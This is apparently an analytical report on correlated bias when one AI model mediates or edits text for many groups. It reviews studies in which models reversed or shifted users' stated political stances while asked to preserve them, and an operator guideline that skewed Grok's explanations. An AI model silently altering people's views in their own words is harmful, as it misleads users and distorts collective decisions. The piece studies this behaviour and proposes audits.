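Now suppose one model serves all the groups and leans 2 points towards the project. Any random errors still cancel, but the 2-point lean remains however many groups take part. If the groups have equal budgets totalling $100 million, the project gains $2 million, compared with a typical random gain or loss of about $160,000. A single group would be unlikely to notice the lean, because it is smaller than the ordinary variation between groups.

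Errors can also be partly shared. If σ is the standard deviation for one group and any two groups' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over n groups is

σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 1,000 groups and σ at 5, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the result from 0.16 to about 1.6 points.

Separate groups using the Habermas Machine shifted in the same direction on certain topics, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. A bias in the shared model could have caused this, but so could good arguments.

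### Nine models editing the same texts

Using several models would help if their leans were unrelated, but *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* gives reason to doubt that they are. The researchers had nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families turn people's single-sentence arguments into social media posts and improve existing Twitter posts. They told every model to keep the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms.

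Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The model's shift was the edited text's score minus the original's. When Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, its average shift was statistically significant on all six topics. On average, the edits made posts less favourable to atheism and more favourable to the other five topics, which included feminism and legal abortion. The other model families' shifts were largely similar, though a few were too small to distinguish from chance.

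The main analysis left out texts that changed sides, because a user would probably not share them. The researchers counted these separately, and the table shows the results for five of the models:

| Change of stance after editing | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, against to for | 60.8% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
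| Feminism, for to against | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty, for to against | 21.8% | 21.1% | 23.1% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Death penalty, against to for | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Atheism, for to against | 19.3% | 17.3% | 19.3% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Atheism, against to for | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Some of these reversals are blatant. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into one that praised a strong woman and carried the hashtag "ProChoice". GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, reversed fewer posts on feminism and the death penalty than the other four. On atheism, it more often erred in the opposite direction. Stronger models may distort people's views less, but one model is not enough to be sure.

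The same classifiers scored every model, so a flaw in them could look like a lean that all the models share. The classifiers were about 87% accurate on the original Twitter posts and only 82% on those about feminism. When the researchers gave Gemma a range of political viewpoints in its instructions, the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the scores respond to a text's stance, but they could still all be a little too high or too low.

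### Why several suppliers may not give independent errors

Evidence from human readers avoids the problem with classifiers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write political opinions by themselves and then with Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. All three models significantly changed readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of 20 numerical scales, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any scale. The writers could edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time.

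However, a habit that models repeat across groups does not always favor one side. The models made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, whichever side they were on. If 60% of people support a policy and the models make everyone seem 4.5 points more extreme, the average apparent position moves by only 0.9 points, because most of the exaggeration cancels out.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lean towards one side on particular issues. Eight models from four families wrote about 212 political issues in response to 1,000 prompts based on real users' requests. Even the two least similar models were only 0.02 apart on average, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns of stance) to 1 (completely different). The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to China's government than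 the others. The models date from 2024, but the result suggests that a supplier from another country may add more variety than a second supplier from the same one, at least on some issues.

Studies of news summaries have found more variety. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that three model families all gave too little space to centrist articles but differed in how far they leaned left or right. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended towards centrist framing, with Grok 4 by far the most willing to express an ideology. The two studies disagree about whether models favour the centre, so a lean in one task may not appear in another, and organisers would need to test models on mediation itself.

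### One guideline for every user

A model can also lean to one side because of its operator's instructions, which affect all of its users at once. On the social network X, users can press "Explain this post" to get background from the company's model, Grok. The researchers who ran the post-editing experiment rebuilt this feature from instructions that X had published. They ran it five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, which produced 1,170 short claims.

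For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most claims agreed and 4% opposed. Overall, Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a post against abortion than with one for abortion rights, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The lean came mainly from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, there was no statistically significant lean. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so an operator could cause a lean on a topic it had never considered. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion. Another model classified the claims, and the researchers did not test whether the claims changed readers' minds.

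### How small edits can add up

The same researchers built a mathematical model of people who repeatedly hear one another's opinions through a biased AI. Opinions run from 0 to 1. The AI keeps a share m of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point, ν, so an opinion x comes out as mx + (1 − m)ν. In each round, people combine the edited opinions they hear with their own starting opinion, which they weight by their stubbornness, λ.

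The calculation is simplest if everyone is identical. If x is their starting opinion and xₜ their opinion in round t, then

xₜ₊₁ = λx + (1 − λ)[mxₜ + (1 − m)ν]

Opinions settle when another round no longer changes them. Calling the settled opinion x* and putting it in place of both xₜ and xₜ₊₁ gives

x*[1 − (1 − λ)m] = λx + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν

x* = [λx + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI pulls towards 0.7 and keeps 90% of each opinion, and people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.52, a shift of 0.02. People's opinions move to 0.518 after one round, 0.533 after two and 0.544 after three, and eventually settle at about 0.595. The final shift of 0.095 is nearly five times the effect of one edit, because the AI keeps editing opinions that its earlier edits have already moved.

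Stubborn people prevent this amplification. If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, opinions settle only 0.018 above where they started, which is less than the effect of one edit. The final shift exceeds a single edit only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which means λ must be below about 0.47 when m is 0.9.

The most important assumption is that every exchange passes through the AI. The final shift in the example falls from 0.095 to about 0.062 if only half of what each person hears has passed through it, and to about 0.017 if only a tenth has. Other assumptions are that people take the edited opinions at face value, that their stubbornness never changes, and that they keep talking until opinions settle.

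The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, using shifts based on Gemma's edits. With 60% of users relying on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large shift, since the ratio also rises when a single edit has little effect.

A group that uses a mediator once is closer to the case of a single edit. The danger would be greater if the model's statements became the input for further statements, as in the proposal to combine tables of ten residents into larger and larger groups. With the same m and ν, three levels of this would move an opinion from 0.5 to 0.554 if nobody corrected the statements along the way.

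People may also resist a model's lean. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved towards language models' predictions after ChatGPT's release. Spiro found no detectable effect after accounting for users' movement towards the actual outcomes. But these users were unusually skilled forecasters, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

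### Arguments about relying on one algorithm

In an "algorithmic monoculture", everyone making a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. Critics worry most about people it shuts out everywhere, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is the same whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the firms share one random ranking or each use their own.

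This reply works because two firms can't hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards are different, since every awards show could honour the same actor. Group statements are more like awards, because 1,000 statements can all leave out the same view. Suppose mediators omit a certain argument a fifth of the time, and people raise it in ten groups. On average, two of the ten statements will omit it, whether the groups use independent mediators or share one model. But the chance that all ten omit it is about one in 10 million with independent mediators, and one in five with a single model that treats the argument the same way every time. The worry about exclusion is therefore more serious for mediators than for hiring.

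Hedden and Raghavan are more sympathetic to the argument that variety produces better information. Independent algorithms make different mistakes, so together they can identify more good candidates. Also, if a good option does badly in its first few trials, everyone who relies on one shared record may give up on it, while people with separate records may keep trying it. A shared mediator that learns from ratings could similarly stop suggesting a useful kind of compromise after a few groups dislike it.

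These advantages depend on the shared algorithm being no better than the alternatives. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Separate algorithms led to better hires than one shared algorithm of the same quality, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. Combining the estimates may be too expensive, though. The case for variety is also weaker if the separate algorithms make similar mistakes, and a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and correct. A town council might therefore reasonably prefer a well-tested shared mediator to a poor one of its own, even if that means making some of the same mistakes as other groups.

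### How much agreement to expect

Judging whether models are too alike requires knowing how often unrelated models would agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, different companies' models could become less independent as they improve.

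*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that such results depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70% overall. Under a baseline that uses only these scores, they would be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The true rate is 66%, because both models usually get the easy questions right. The extra eight points come from differences in question difficulty, not from any connection between the models.

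When Jo and colleagues adjusted Kim and colleagues' data for question difficulty, the apparent excess agreement fell sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess disappeared, because the method counted those models' shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. It is still unclear what baseline would suit the free text that mediators write.

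The choice of measure matters for forecasts as well. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Taken at face value, this means averaging the three would reduce the spread of their errors by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. But Spiro measured error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On this measure, a model that always answered 40% and one that always answered 60% would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome would vary. The high correlation may therefore be weaker evidence that the models are similar than it seems.

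The evidence from edited posts is less vulnerable to this problem. Researchers can compare each edited post with its original, so they can measure a shift without estimating how often unrelated models would agree.

### Several models, local instructions and wider audits

Spreading groups across several models helps only as much as the models' leans differ. If four models all lean 2 points towards the same project, the average lean is still 2 points. An organiser would do better to test models on the question the groups will discuss and choose some that lean in opposite directions. Letting each group choose among drafts from several models could also help, but the drafts might all lean the same way. Developers might also be able to train models so that their errors don't coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines the theoretical limits of doing this while keeping each model accurate.

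Another option is to let each group write its own instructions. Instructions can change a model's lean considerably. When the researchers gave Gemma more conservative viewpoints, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. Removing a lean is harder. All nine models in the main experiment had instructions to preserve the writer's meaning, but their edits still shifted it. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues explicitly told models to preserve the writer's stance, but this did not significantly reduce the models' tendency to make it seem more extreme. Using a reward model to choose among several drafts reduced this tendency, but writers were then less willing to accept the AI's text.

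Local instructions could also make groups' errors less alike, since different groups would ask for different things. But they would give whoever writes them more influence over the group's result. A local official might write instructions that favour the council's plan, so group members should be able to see and change them.

Auditors can detect a shared lean by comparing results across many groups. Suppose groups' decisions vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 2 points at the usual significance level. The auditor would need to randomly assign about 100 groups to use the model and another 100 to work without it. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the test would need four times as many groups. A company that serves 1,000 groups could run such a test, which is too large for a single residents' association.

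Auditors would need to test each topic separately. The models in the editing experiment generally expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to shift people's posts against it. If an organiser relies on several models, auditors should also compare them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models' behaviour is related and checking whether those relationships predict a failure that matters. For mediators, that could mean checking whether models that write similar statements also leave out the same minority arguments.

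The law may not require any of this. The researchers who tested X's feature argue that European Union rules probably don't cover the leans they found. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to tools intended to influence how people vote, and that is not a writing assistant's stated purpose. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to investigate certain "systemic risks", but it is unclear whether slanted text that is neither illegal nor false would count. A public body could still make an audit a condition of buying a mediator.
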